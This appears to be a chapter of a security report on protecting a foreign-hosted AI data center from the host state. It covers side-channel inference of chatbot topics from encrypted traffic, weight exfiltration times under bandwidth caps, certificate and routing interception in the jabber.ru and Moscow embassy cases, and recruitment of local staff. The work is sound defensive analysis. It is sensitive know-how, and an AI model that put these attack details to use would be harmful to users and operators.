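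Zhang and colleagues also found that a provider's defences may not protect the user. They divided current services into seven types and judged only one fully defended, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. They did not attack those chatbots. Other firms build their own chatbots on these companies' models, and even if the provider groups tokens together, the other firm's website may separate them before sending them to the user. About 90 percent of the time, the researchers could tell which of ten topics a user of such a chatbot was discussing.

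In a later benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models, for 60,000 conversations in all. A classifier identified the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy. Using only the encrypted traffic from the responses, it also identified the type of request, such as coding or mathematics, for 67 percent of prompts that were not in its training data, compared with 17 percent by guessing.

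The researchers also tested teams of AI agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task. Classifiers used the traffic of a single agent to identify which of ten kinds of task the team was doing. They were right 66.5 or 78 percent of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. All the models were small and ran on the researchers' own server. The classifiers also only had to choose among categories they had been trained on, while a real eavesdropper would face many more possibilities.

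Some techniques that make models faster add to the problem. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks which to accept. The number accepted depends on the text and affects packet sizes. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an experiment that recognised queries this way with over 90 percent accuracy.

The host state's carriers know which subscriber is behind each local address, an advantage that none of these experiments includes. The state can therefore link a guess about a conversation's topic to a named subscriber. Even without guessing the topic, it can see that a ministry employee used the model for an hour on the night before a leak.

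### Disguising the traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures on models that were especially hard to protect:

| Measure | How it works | Classifier's score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
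| Packet injection | Sends fake messages between real ones | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

For most other models, batching five or more tokens removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical with current techniques, though better techniques might make it practical again. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

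The later benchmark's results are a reason to combine defences. Pouryousef and colleagues could identify the model from bursts, which are runs of packets in the same direction, almost as well as from all their measurements together. Removing packet sizes or timing from the data hardly affected accuracy, so a defence that disguises only one of them would probably give little protection. Rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2 to 69.5 percent, still far above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

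The operator can go further by sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Text is compact enough to make this practical. A model that writes 50 tokens a second, at four characters each, produces about 1.6 kilobits per second. If the operator sends 1,000 bytes five times a second, whether or not there is new text, each stream takes 40 kilobits per second. At that rate, 100,000 simultaneous streams take 4 gigabits per second, which a large data center can spare. The eavesdropper would still see when an answer began and roughly how long it lasted, unless the operator kept sending filler afterwards.

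Well-made padding can therefore remove most of the host's ability to infer a conversation's topic from its encrypted traffic. If users connect directly over a local carrier, the host can still see who they are, when they use the service and how much.

### Recording now and decrypting later

An intelligence service that can't read encrypted traffic today can store it in the hope of decrypting it later. GCHQ's buffer held only a few days of traffic because it took in everything. A delivery of model weights is much easier to keep, since a terabyte fits on one ordinary disk. It is also easy to recognise, because it is probably the largest transfer into the site in the weeks before a new model appears.

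An eavesdropper might one day use a quantum computer to decrypt recorded traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, the two sides use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the data with a faster symmetric cipher. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind older key-agreement methods. An eavesdropper who had recorded the opening messages could then work out the key and read everything after them. Nobody is known to have a quantum computer powerful enough to do this. McDonald and Bar Or note that experts generally consider the symmetric ciphers themselves safe against known quantum attacks.

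Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable step with a mathematical problem that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The U.S. standards institute NIST published its first standard for this, ML-KEM, in August 2024. The major browsers and many large web services now support it, usually together with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. An operator can require it immediately on links between its own sites. For customer connections, the operator has to either accept older methods or turn away people with outdated software. Digital signatures are changing more slowly, but this is less urgent because forging a signature in ten years won't decrypt traffic recorded today.

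How much this matters for weights depends on why someone wants them. If algorithms keep improving at the rate given earlier, matching a $100 million model would cost about $3,000 after ten years, and the stolen weights would have almost no commercial value. But the weights could still be dangerous, and a recorded conversation could still identify a journalist's source.

A stolen key could expose the weights much sooner. Modern TLS makes a fresh key for each connection and then discards it, so a server's long-term key can't decrypt old recordings. An encrypted file lacks this protection if the operator stores it under the key used for the transfer. Anyone who copied the file at the border can decrypt it if they get that key a year later. The operator should therefore re-encrypt the weights under a new key when they arrive and destroy the site's copy of the transfer key. It should also send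 the transfer key separately from the weights, by courier or over a link with post-quantum key exchange.

### Two encryptors and no direct link

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the strictest published rules for links between AI sites. Traffic between two sites must pass through at least two inline encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers. The second encrypts the first one's output, so a flaw in one product alone would not expose the traffic. The rule follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products.

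If each of the two encryptors had a 10 percent chance of having a flaw the host could exploit, the chance that both did would be 1 percent, provided the flaws were independent. The flaws won't be independent if both devices were held together at customs or if one administrator holds the keys to both. The operator should ship the devices separately and assign them to different staff. It needs few encryptors, so it can inspect each one in detail.

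Each device must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the U.S. standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 requires a device to erase its secrets if someone opens its cover. Government bodies and their contractors can also get encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable, and they have not settled whether Level 3 is enough against the attackers they consider.

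They also leave open how to provide backups for encryptors that stop all traffic when they fail. This is a problem where the host state can disrupt the power or the line. If a failed encryptor takes a busy service offline, staff will be tempted to bypass it for a short time. A second pair of encryptors on another cable removes most of that temptation.

Within a campus, cables from the machines that hold weights must run through a protected distribution system whenever they leave the secure zone. This system consists of hardened or monitored conduits that make it hard to reach the cable unnoticed. American rules for secure rooms require it only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. It can protect a cable between two buildings, but not one that crosses an entire foreign country, because nobody can guard a conduit of that length.

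The draft uses the term "weight enclave" for a group of machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Large transfers travel on encrypted disks, so a new model would reach a site abroad by courier and pass through customs. Training one model across several sites would become very difficult, though the draft mentions, as a speculative idea, sites that exchange their results by disk once a day.

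Thiergart and colleagues ban these direct links because they don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryptors in series. They list this among their main open questions and invite evidence either way. A capable state would probably find it easier to exploit flaws in each encryptor or recruit the people who manage the keys than to break the ciphers mathematically. A link fast enough to deliver weights is also fast enough for a thief who controls the machines at one end to steal them.

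The draft bans connections to outside networks, so a site that serves the public can't comply. Such a site can still use the double encryptors for its administrators' connections home and have its weights delivered on disk. If the host only copies traffic, these measures probably prevent it from obtaining the weights through the cable.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Encryption doesn't stop a thief who already controls a server from sending the weights out over the operator's own connection. The draft's answer is an outbound bandwidth cap, a limit built into hardware on how many bits per second can leave the enclave. It works even if nobody notices the attempt. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *C* bits per second, the transfer takes at least 8*S*/*C* seconds. For one terabyte, that gives:

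| Outbound limit | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 4 Gbit/s | 33 minutes |
| 160 Mbit/s | 14 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A research site whose staff need only short reports could manage with a cap of 1 megabit per second. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about three months to send, giving the operator a good chance of noticing the theft. A site that serves customers needs a much higher cap. Sending text to 100,000 people at 1.6 kilobits per second each requires 160 megabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in about 14 hours. Storing the weights less precisely could make them four times smaller and cut the time to three and a half hours. A careful thief might use only 5 percent of the capacity so that the traffic looked normal, and would still get the full terabyte out in under 12 days.

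Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap depends on the weights being much larger than the output the site needs to send. Where this is false, they call for other controls. The site in this example sends about 1.7 terabytes of answers a day, which is more than the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Images would increase the output further, since a one-megabyte image takes as much capacity as 83 minutes of streamed text. The operator could run image generation at another site.

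The operator could also cap each copy of the model separately. Suppose the site runs 1,000 copies, each serving 100 people and needing only 160 kilobits per second. With each copy capped at that rate, a thief who controlled one would need about 19 months to send a terabyte. A thief who controlled all 1,000 could send a different piece of the data from each and finish in about 14 hours. Separate caps help against an implant in a few servers but not against malicious software that reaches them all.

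These caps conflict with padding, which sends more data than necessary. The fixed-size messages described earlier would need 4 gigabits per second, and a site-wide cap at that level would allow the weights to be copied out in 33 minutes. The operator can avoid this by putting the cap between the model servers and separate gateway machines that hold no weights. The gateways receive unpadded answers through the cap and pad them before sending them to customers.

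Even with a bandwidth cap of 1 megabit per second, a 256-bit key can be sent out in about a quarter of a millisecond. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. A one-terabyte drive can be smaller than a stick of chewing gum, and carrying a full one out in two minutes moves the weights at about 67 gigabits per second.

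## Protecting routes, domain names and certificates

Encryption stops a host that only copies traffic from reading it, but a host that controls the line can also put its own machine between the user and the server. That machine answers the user in the server's place, decrypts what arrives, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) explains that interception used to be mostly passive copying. Snowden's disclosures in 2013 then pushed much of the internet to encrypt by default, which gave eavesdroppers more reason to intercept connections this way.

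TLS normally prevents this because the server must present a certificate for its domain name. An interceptor must either obtain a false certificate that the user's device will accept or change which certificates the device accepts. An unknown party in Germany obtained false certificates in 2023, and a Russian intelligence group has changed which certificates the devices of diplomats in Moscow accept.

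### How a server proves its name

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. Networks find a route to that address with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. BGP itself doesn't check these announcements, so a network can attract someone else's traffic by announcing addresses that aren't its own, which is called route hijacking.

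A host state can have a carrier give its subscribers a false address for the operator's domain name, or announce a false route. Either would send users to the wrong machine, but that machine still couldn't complete an encrypted connection without a certificate for that name. Certificates come from certificate authorities, organisations whose signatures browsers and other programs accept.

Certificate authorities usually check automatically whether an applicant controls a domain name. Under the rules of the CA/Browser Forum (2026), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common standards, an authority can, for example, give the applicant a random value to put in a file on the website or in a DNS record. If the authority finds the value there, it signs a certificate for the applicant's key.

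This check is weak if all traffic to the server passes through one network. Whoever controls that network can request a certificate, intercept the authority's visit before it reaches the server and supply the expected value, without stealing a key or breaking any encryption. In *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on the forum of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, one participant notes that internet providers and governments can pass the check this way.

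### The wiretap on jabber.ru

Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service founded in 2000. Its administrators had moved it to Germany because of the risk of government surveillance in Russia, according to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*. In 2023 it used one machine at the hosting company Hetzner and two virtual servers at Linode, all in Germany. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes how someone intercepted the service's traffic. ValdikSS is a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher who worked on the investigation.

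On 18 April 2023, someone obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for jabber.ru that its administrators had not requested. Two more followed on 25 April, each covering both jabber.ru and its sister domain, xmpp.ru. On 18 July the interceptor obtained another certificate for each domain, and at about the same time the Hetzner machine lost its network link for 19 seconds, possibly because someone was inserting equipment into the line.

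The earliest confirmed date of interception is 21 July, when an outside scanner recorded one of the false certificates on the Linode servers. The interception may have begun in April and lasted until 19 October. During the confirmed period, it affected every connection to one of the two ports (numbered entrances to a server) that chat programs used. The interceptor could read messages and act as any user without knowing the password, for example by downloading stored conversations or sending new messages. End-to-end encryption protected only users who had checked each other's keys.

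The interceptor obtained a new certificate for xmpp.ru on 13 October but forgot to renew the one for jabber.ru, which expired on 16 October. An administrator who connected that day got a warning about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was current. He and his helpers searched the logs, program files and memory for a break-in and found none.

The investigators noticed that connections to the affected port seemed to come from a machine right next to the server, no matter how far away the user was. At Linode, an extra machine answered that port itself and forwarded all other traffic to the real server. Public logs also listed the false certificates. The interception stopped shortly after the investigators ran network tests and contacted both companies on 18 October. When ValdikSS published the findings two days later, the extra machine was still in the path of traffic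 to at least one Linode server.

Based on changes to both companies' networks, ValdikSS believes that German police required the two companies to set up a lawful interception, but nobody has produced a court order. ValdikSS thought it possible, but much harder to believe, that intruders had broken into both networks. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also suspects the German state, perhaps acting with others, and mentions the unlikely possibility that both companies voluntarily helped a foreign government. Neither company nor the German authorities had answered The Record's questions when it published its story, and a secret order would probably have prevented the companies from confirming that it existed.

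### The embassies in Moscow

In July 2025, Microsoft reported that a group it calls Secret Blizzard had been spying on foreign embassies in Moscow since at least 2024. The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA attributes the group to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Microsoft confirmed for the first time that the group operated inside Russian internet providers, probably with the help of the country's lawful interception system.

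When a Windows computer joins a network, it sends an unencrypted request to a Microsoft address to test the connection. Hotel and airport networks often respond with a login page. Secret Blizzard instead redirected the computer at the provider to its own page, which probably showed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a program. The program, disguised as a Kaspersky antivirus installer, requested administrator rights.

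If the user agreed, the program installed two root certificates. Whoever holds a root certificate's private key can issue certificates for any website that the device will accept, so the group no longer had to get a false certificate from a public authority. Microsoft assesses that the group could read most of the victim's browsing, including some login details.

The program also loosened the firewall and created a hidden administrator account with a password that never expired, which gave the group control of the laptop. The account stays there when the owner connects to another network, whereas the false root certificate is useful only while the group can intercept the laptop's traffic. Microsoft saw no direct attempt to spread to other machines, though the new settings made that easier. If the laptop's owner administers AI servers, control of it could be more useful to the group than any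 data in its browser.

### What each defence would have changed

Several defences already exist against false routes, names and certificates. They would have affected the two cases very differently:

| Defence | How it works | Effect on jabber.ru | Effect in Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private certificate authority or pinned keys | Machines accept only keys their owner has approved | Protects links between servers, but not ordinary users who rely on public authorities | Protects any connection that ignores the device's own list of root certificates |
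| Certificate transparency monitoring | The owner watches public logs for certificates it didn't request | A warning in April instead of October | None, since the group could make certificates without a public authority |
| Issuance limit tied to an account (CAA) | A DNS record lists the only account that may obtain certificates | Probably prevents the false certificates | None, for the same reason |
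| DNSSEC | Signatures reveal forged DNS records | Stops the interceptor from hiding the CAA record | Little |
| Signed routes (RPKI) | Networks can reject a route announced by the wrong network | None, since traffic took its normal path | None, since traffic took its normal path |
| Validation from several locations | The authority repeats its check from distant networks | None, since every check reached the same intercepted line | None |
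| Tunnel ending abroad | Traffic crosses the country inside an encrypted connection to a trusted network | Moves the public entrance outside the German companies' networks | Prevents the redirection if all traffic uses the tunnel |

Jabber.ru had a tunnel from its Linode servers, which only forwarded traffic as an alternative route, to its Hetzner machine. Both ends were in Germany, and the interceptor covered both. Using a second hosting company does little against a state that can give orders to both companies, although it does protect against a failure at one of them.

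### Links between the operator's own machines

The site and the operator's home country exchange key requests, administrators' commands and security logs. The operator controls the machines at both ends, so it doesn't need a public certificate authority to identify them. It can run a private one, keep the root key offline at home, and configure its machines to accept only certificates signed with that key. The CA/Browser Forum's rules don't cover private authorities, so the operator can set stricter rules of its own.

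For the most sensitive links, the operator can also pin keys, which means storing the public key of the machine at the other end. Both machines should have to prove their identity to each other. Otherwise, an impostor who can't pose as the key server might still pose as one of the machines requesting keys from it.

With these measures, a false DNS answer or a hijacked route can bring traffic to the wrong machine, but the connection will fail, even if that machine presents a false certificate from a public authority. The host state can still interrupt the link, and an intruder who steals a server's private key can pose as that server.

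Consistent with this, the jabber.ru investigators saw that data from the Hetzner machine reached Linode unaltered through the tunnel, and that the interceptor changed it only after it left the tunnel on its way to the user. This doesn't show that the tunnel would have resisted an attack, because the interceptor had no need to attack it.

Pinning can lock the operator out of its own site if the operator loses a pinned key, so it should pin a spare key in advance and keep the private half in a safe in its home country. The machines should refuse a connection with the wrong key instead of showing a warning that tired staff can dismiss. If the host state causes repeated failures, someone will eventually suggest switching off the check until service is restored.

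If servers at the site download software updates directly from suppliers, they again depend on public certificate authorities. The operator can instead download and check updates in its home country, sign them with its own key, and send them to the site over the private link.

### Limiting who can get a public certificate

Customers' browsers don't trust the operator's private certificate authority by default, so a public service needs a certificate from a public authority. Any public authority, including one the operator has never dealt with, could issue a false certificate for the service's domain name. A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in DNS lists which authorities may issue certificates for a name, and the others must refuse.

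A basic CAA record may not be enough, because an interceptor can request a certificate from the same authority the owner uses. An extension to the standard lets the record also specify the owner's account with that authority, so the interceptor would also need the account's private key. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, whose author also wrote the extension, concludes that, based on what is known, the extension would have prevented the jabber.ru attack. The operator should keep the account key in its home country and send finished certificates to the site.

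The extension can also limit the type of check. If the operator allows only a DNS check and keeps its DNS servers outside the host country, controlling the cable to the data center no longer helps anyone pass the check.

Certificate authorities were slow to adopt the extension because every new feature makes their work more complex and even a small failure can lead to a wrongly issued certificate, according to Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* (2026). In February 2026, Google's Chrome team began requiring it from authorities that support ACME, the usual protocol for automatic issuance. In May, the authorities voted 22 to 1 to make it compulsory, and Apple, Google and Mozilla agreed, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026). The rule takes effect on 15 March 2027.

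Until then, an operator can list a single authority that already enforces account limits, such as Let's Encrypt. Every other authority must then refuse requests because it isn't on the list. In *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, a thread on the Let's Encrypt forum, a user reports a test in which Let's Encrypt rejected a request because of the account limit. But an authority that breaks the rules, or that a government coerces, could still ignore the record.

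An interceptor who can forge DNS answers could hide the CAA record from the certificate authority. DNSSEC prevents this by signing DNS records, and the authority can trace the signatures back to the root of the naming system. Since March 2026, authorities have had to check these signatures if the domain uses DNSSEC, according to Certera's *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates*.

DNSSEC depends on the registry that runs the top-level domain, such as .de or .ae. A registry can replace the signing keys it lists for a name, so the operator shouldn't use the host country's national domain for the site. German authorities, for example, would have needed the Russian registry's help to replace the keys listed for jabber.ru. The operator should also hold its own DNSSEC signing key, because a DNS company holding it could receive a secret order. A replaced key is hard to hide from someone who checks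 regularly, but in 2023 no public log recorded such changes.

### Checking from several places

The CA/Browser Forum also requires certificate authorities to repeat their ownership checks from distant networks. They have had to use at least four remote locations since June 2026 and will need at least five from 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the five internet registry regions. When an authority uses two to five remote locations, no more than one may fail to confirm the result.

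This makes route hijacking less useful because a false route often attracts only part of the internet's traffic. Suppose it attracts half, and each location independently has an even chance of being in that half. The attacker has to deceive the authority's main location and all but one of the remote ones. The chance of success is about 38 percent with two remote locations, 16 percent with four and 9 percent with five.

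A host state that controls the last stretch of cable can answer every multi-location check, because even checks from five continents must cross that cable to reach the server. These checks mainly protect the site from a third state that tries to divert its traffic from far away.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of internet addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them (*A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, 2025). Networks that check these statements can reject an announcement from the wrong network. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that valid statements covered 60.3 percent of routes worldwide, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) puts coverage at 67.4 percent of announced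 address blocks by the end of June 2026.

Coverage varies by region. Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update* reports 74.1 percent for the registry that serves Europe and the Middle East, 55.5 percent for the Asia-Pacific region and 52.5 percent for the registry that serves the United States. Coverage can change quickly. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that a campaign by China's registry raised the country's coverage from 4 to 81 percent.

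An operator can sign its own routes whatever the regional average is, and it should ask its carriers whether they reject invalid ones. But the signature covers only the network where a route starts, so an attacker can still announce a false path that shows the correct starting network. A newer signed record, ASPA, lists a network's actual providers, which would expose many such paths. Only about 0.5 percent of networks had published one in early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

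### Noticing a false certificate

If someone gets a false certificate despite these limits, certificate transparency gives the operator a good chance of finding out. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without proof of logging. An operator can check the logs against its own records and investigate any certificate it did not request. By monitoring the logs, the jabber.ru administrators could have received a warning on about 18 April, roughly three months before the first confirmed interception and six months before they noticed it.

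A certificate that browsers will accept is difficult to hide from the logs. Participants in the Let's Encrypt discussion point out that several companies, each running a different log, would have to break the rules. A log's operator typically has 24 hours to publish a certificate after promising to do so, and other people check whether it does. But an interceptor can use the certificate immediately, so even a perfect monitor may detect it a day late, which may give the host enough time to read the conversation it wanted.

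Most other programs are less strict than browsers and accept a certificate that appears in no log. In 2023 the industry's rules still allowed certificate authorities to issue one. This matters to an AI company because many of its customers use the model through their own software instead of a web page. The operator can give those customers a connection library that requires proof of logging or pins the operator's keys.

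The operator can also connect to its own service as a customer would and check which key it receives. A careful host could leave these test connections alone, or intercept only one journalist's connections. Tests are therefore more useful if they come from many ordinary connections in the host country. Such tests would probably have exposed the jabber.ru interception, which affected everyone who used the intercepted port.

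Channel binding can stop an interceptor who has a valid certificate. The user's program and the server each include a fingerprint of their encrypted connection in the login. An interceptor has one connection to the user and another to the server, so the fingerprints differ and the login fails. Jabber.ru had not enabled this feature. An AI operator can build something similar into its own apps but can't add it to every customer's browser.

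With these measures, the operator will probably notice if the host uses a false certificate against its public service. The host could still coerce a certificate authority or target a few programs that don't check the logs. If it can't get a false certificate, it may instead try to steal the real server's private key, which leaves no trace in any log.

### Staff laptops

Staff who live in the host country use its networks at home, in hotels and on their phones. Microsoft recommends that organizations in Moscow send all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network. It also suggests using a provider whose infrastructure the local state doesn't control, such as a satellite service. The host may still require a licence for the satellite equipment.

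The tunnel has to start before the laptop sends anything else. Secret Blizzard used the connection test that Windows runs when it joins a network, so a tunnel opened by the user a minute later would have been too late. The operator can give staff a small router that opens the tunnel automatically, and block the laptop from connecting any other way. The router should check the far end of the tunnel against a pinned key, so that the provider can't pose as the operator's network.

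A host can block the tunnel and wait until someone facing a deadline connects without it. The operator should tell staff in advance that they may stop work when this happens without being blamed for the delay. It should also withhold administrator rights on staff laptops, which would probably have stopped the fake antivirus installer in Moscow from adding its root certificates.

The operator can detect most of the remaining attacks by regularly comparing each laptop's root certificates and administrator accounts with an approved list. It should run this check from outside the laptop where possible, since malware with administrator rights could falsify the results. Administrators also need a separate machine for managing servers, with no web browser or email. If that machine connects to a local network without its tunnel, the operator should replace it and its keys, because deleting a suspicious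 certificate would leave any hidden account in place.

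## Guarding the site with local staff

If the host's intelligence service can't intercept the operator's connections, it may still be able to get into the building. A large site needs guards, cleaners and cooling technicians around the clock, and the operator will usually hire them through local companies. The service can recruit one of these workers, place its own agent among them, or make a deal with the owner of one of the companies.

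### What the job itself allows

A guard can let a visitor in without logging the visit, or patrol the far side of the site while someone else works in a plant room. At the front desk, the guard can photograph camera screens and badge records, which show who enters the key room, when shifts change and who tends to work alone. A cleaner enters many rooms when the offices are empty. A cooling technician has good reason to bring tools into a server hall and open panels, and can leave a pump in a state that requires another visit next month.

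None of these jobs lets anyone decrypt data. The host would use these workers mainly to get a specialist to the right rack, or to learn which of the operator's own employees to approach.

A young Norwegian who guarded the U.S. embassy in Oslo collected this second kind of information for Russia and Iran. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld his conviction for spying and sentenced him to three and a half years, according to Norway's News in English's *US Embassy security guard loses his appeal of espionage charges* (2026). He had contacted the Russians himself, then the Iranians, because he objected to American attitudes on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Much of what he passed on was reportedly about who came and went during his shifts. Nasz Dziennik's *Norwegia* (2026), a Polish newspaper report, adds employees' names, home addresses, cars and families, as well as security procedures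 and floor plans. It reports that each country paid him about 40,000 zloty (roughly €9,000).

The guard admitted sharing information but denied that it could do serious harm. His lawyer said the court had accepted that none of it was confidential, and expected to appeal to the Supreme Court. A list of employees' addresses and families could still help someone recruit or threaten one of them. The case also shows that local staff can give states other than the host access, and that a background check can't find foreign contacts a guard makes after the check.

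The company that employs the guards can help the host state's intelligence service more than any single guard can. It draws up the shifts, so it can put a particular person at a particular door on a given night. It has spare uniforms, and it can ask its guards for visitor lists "for billing" without telling them who will read them. It also needs a licence from the state, which may be its largest customer, so the company's owner may find a discreet request hard to refuse.

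### How embassies divide the work

Embassies usually have local guards on the outside and cleared citizens of their own country on the inside. The host state's own guards stand beyond both. Russian security service guards, for example, help watch the perimeter of the U.S. embassy in Moscow. In June 2016 one of them tackled and injured an American diplomat who, according to U.S. officials, had just shown him an embassy badge (*U.S. expels two Russians in connection with diplomat altercation in Moscow*).

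The American rules for secure rooms apply the same division to alarms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications require the alarm system's control unit to be inside the secure room, and allow only people who work there to switch the system on or off. An alarm stays on the display until someone with a security clearance resets it. A local guard who wants to help an intruder can therefore ignore an alarm but can't erase it.

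Keeping local staff out of sensitive jobs is expensive, and embassies have often struggled to do it. *Moscow Security* (1980), a memo in the CIA's archive, records concern that local employees held a large number and broad range of jobs at the Moscow embassy. In the early 1990s the embassy nevertheless replaced some American contract workers with Russians. The Moscow Times quoted a manager at the contractor saying that Americans "cost too much", partly because they needed top-secret security checks.

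In 2017 Russia retaliated for sanctions by ordering hundreds of American diplomatic and technical staff to leave, according to Snopes (2017). The State Department then hired a Russian company, Elite Security, to help guard its missions there. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the contract was worth $2.8 million, had no competing bids, and covered the Moscow embassy and three consulates. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Viktor Budanov, a former KGB officer who was once Vladimir Putin's boss, had founded the company and that Budanov's son now ran it.

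The State Department did not dispute the contract. It said it had vetted the company and everyone associated with it "with relevant national and local agencies" (Associated Press, 2017). An official said the arrangement would not increase the threat. Budanov's past doesn't prove that the guards spied on anyone, and the department may have judged that local guards at the outer gates could learn little that Russia didn't already know. But if the local agencies were Russian, the vetting relied partly on the government that the embassy had most reason to worry about. An AI operator that relies on host records to vet its guards has the same problem.

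Another case from the same embassy supports limiting what local employees can reach. In mid-2017 the State Department declined to renew the access of a Russian employed there by the U.S. Secret Service. The U.S. Secret Service (2017) attributed the decision to information from a scheduled periodic check. The Guardian reported that the employee was thought to have had full access to secret data for a decade. The U.S. Secret Service (2018) denied this and said that its local staff only translated, arranged contacts and did office work. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its account is right, limiting the job protected its secrets more than vetting did, because the vetting raised a concern only after years of employment.

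### Escorts, pairs and double doors

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft divides an AI company's jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People at the highest level, called custodians, may enter the closed rooms without an escort, but two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and employees one level lower, needs a custodian as an escort, and staff must log everything a visitor does.

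These rules require a large staff. Covering one post day and night takes about five employees, allowing for leave and sickness, so keeping two custodians in a closed area takes about ten. A site with six such areas would need about 60, not counting visitor escorts.

A custodian who works for the host can't be alone with a server unless their partner leaves or looks away. If two of the 60 custodians work for the host, however, they may eventually be paired. If the operator draws pairs at random for six areas and three shifts a day, it forms 6,570 pairs a year. Sixty people can form 1,770 different pairs, so the two agents will be together about four times a year. In its discussion of dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues use, NIST recommends rotating duties to reduce collusion. Rotation works better here if nobody learns the pairings until the shift begins, because the agents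 then have little time to prepare and may not know about each other.

Escorts protect the servers only if they understand the work. An untrained escort would struggle to tell a technician repairing a cooling valve from one fitting a small device behind it. The operator can give escorts a written plan of each job, with photographs of how the equipment should look afterwards. The operator can also put pumps and valves outside the server halls, as with the utility's equipment.

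Thiergart and colleagues also require a small lobby with interlocking doors at every entrance to the closed rooms. The second door opens only after the first has closed, sensors check that only one person is inside, and that person needs at least two kinds of proof of identity, such as a badge and a fingerprint. This prevents a guard from holding the door for a friend. But if the guard company issues the badges, it can give the friend a valid one, so the operator should manage the badges from its home country and have its own staff maintain the doors.

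Under dual authorization, two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve each operation on the weights, such as copying them or changing who can use them. The operator can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. If one approver is always in the home country, the host also has to recruit someone there. One person should be able to stop an operation, since waiting for a second could be dangerous in an emergency.

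The controls have different effects depending on who works for the host:

| Control | One guard, cleaner or technician | The whole local company | One custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two authorised people always present | Can't be alone with the servers | Same, if its employees never count as one of the two | Partner can see and report misconduct |
| Continuous escort | Can do only what the escort misses | Can send a trained agent as a technician, but still under escort | Fails if this custodian is the only escort |
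| Interlocking doors | A guard can't let an extra person through | Fails if the company controls the badges or repairs the doors | Can enter, but can't bring in someone without a badge |
| Dual authorization | No part of the key | No part of the key | Can't act without the second approver |

With these controls, the operator can detect an attempt to reach the weights through one local worker. The host can still learn who works at the site and when. A guard company that works for the host can also let a team of intruders walk unchallenged to the first door the company doesn't control.

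### Who answers the alarm

If intruders try to force their way in, the operator depends on how long the wall holds and who comes to help. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the American alarm standard, which requires responders to arrive within 5 minutes if secrets are in open storage, meaning accessible in the room, and within 15 minutes if they are locked in approved safes while the room is empty. A hall of running servers is closer to open storage, because even a shielded rack isn't a safe.

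The original American rules for sites abroad require more than a fast response. They allow open storage only if cleared Americans are in the building day and night or staff the room continuously, and they advise against open storage altogether in higher-threat countries. Even for closed storage, the walls must resist a break-in for five minutes. Responders may take 15 minutes, so the safe has to protect its contents for the other ten.

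A company abroad usually has to call the host's police for an armed response. At an average of 60 kilometers an hour, a police car takes five minutes to travel five kilometers, so a five-minute response standard would leave no time for the call. Many data centers are even farther from a police station. Even police based across the road might not protect the site if the intruders worked for the same state. The police might follow instructions to arrive late, or arrive on time and insist on searching the server halls. An intelligence service could therefore set off an alarm to get officers inside.

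The host state's intelligence service could also set off alarms repeatedly, both to see who responds and how quickly and to make the guards stop taking alarms seriously. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a technical investigation if an alarm zone has more than one false alarm in 30 days. An operator abroad should treat a series of unexplained alarms as possible preparation for a break-in.

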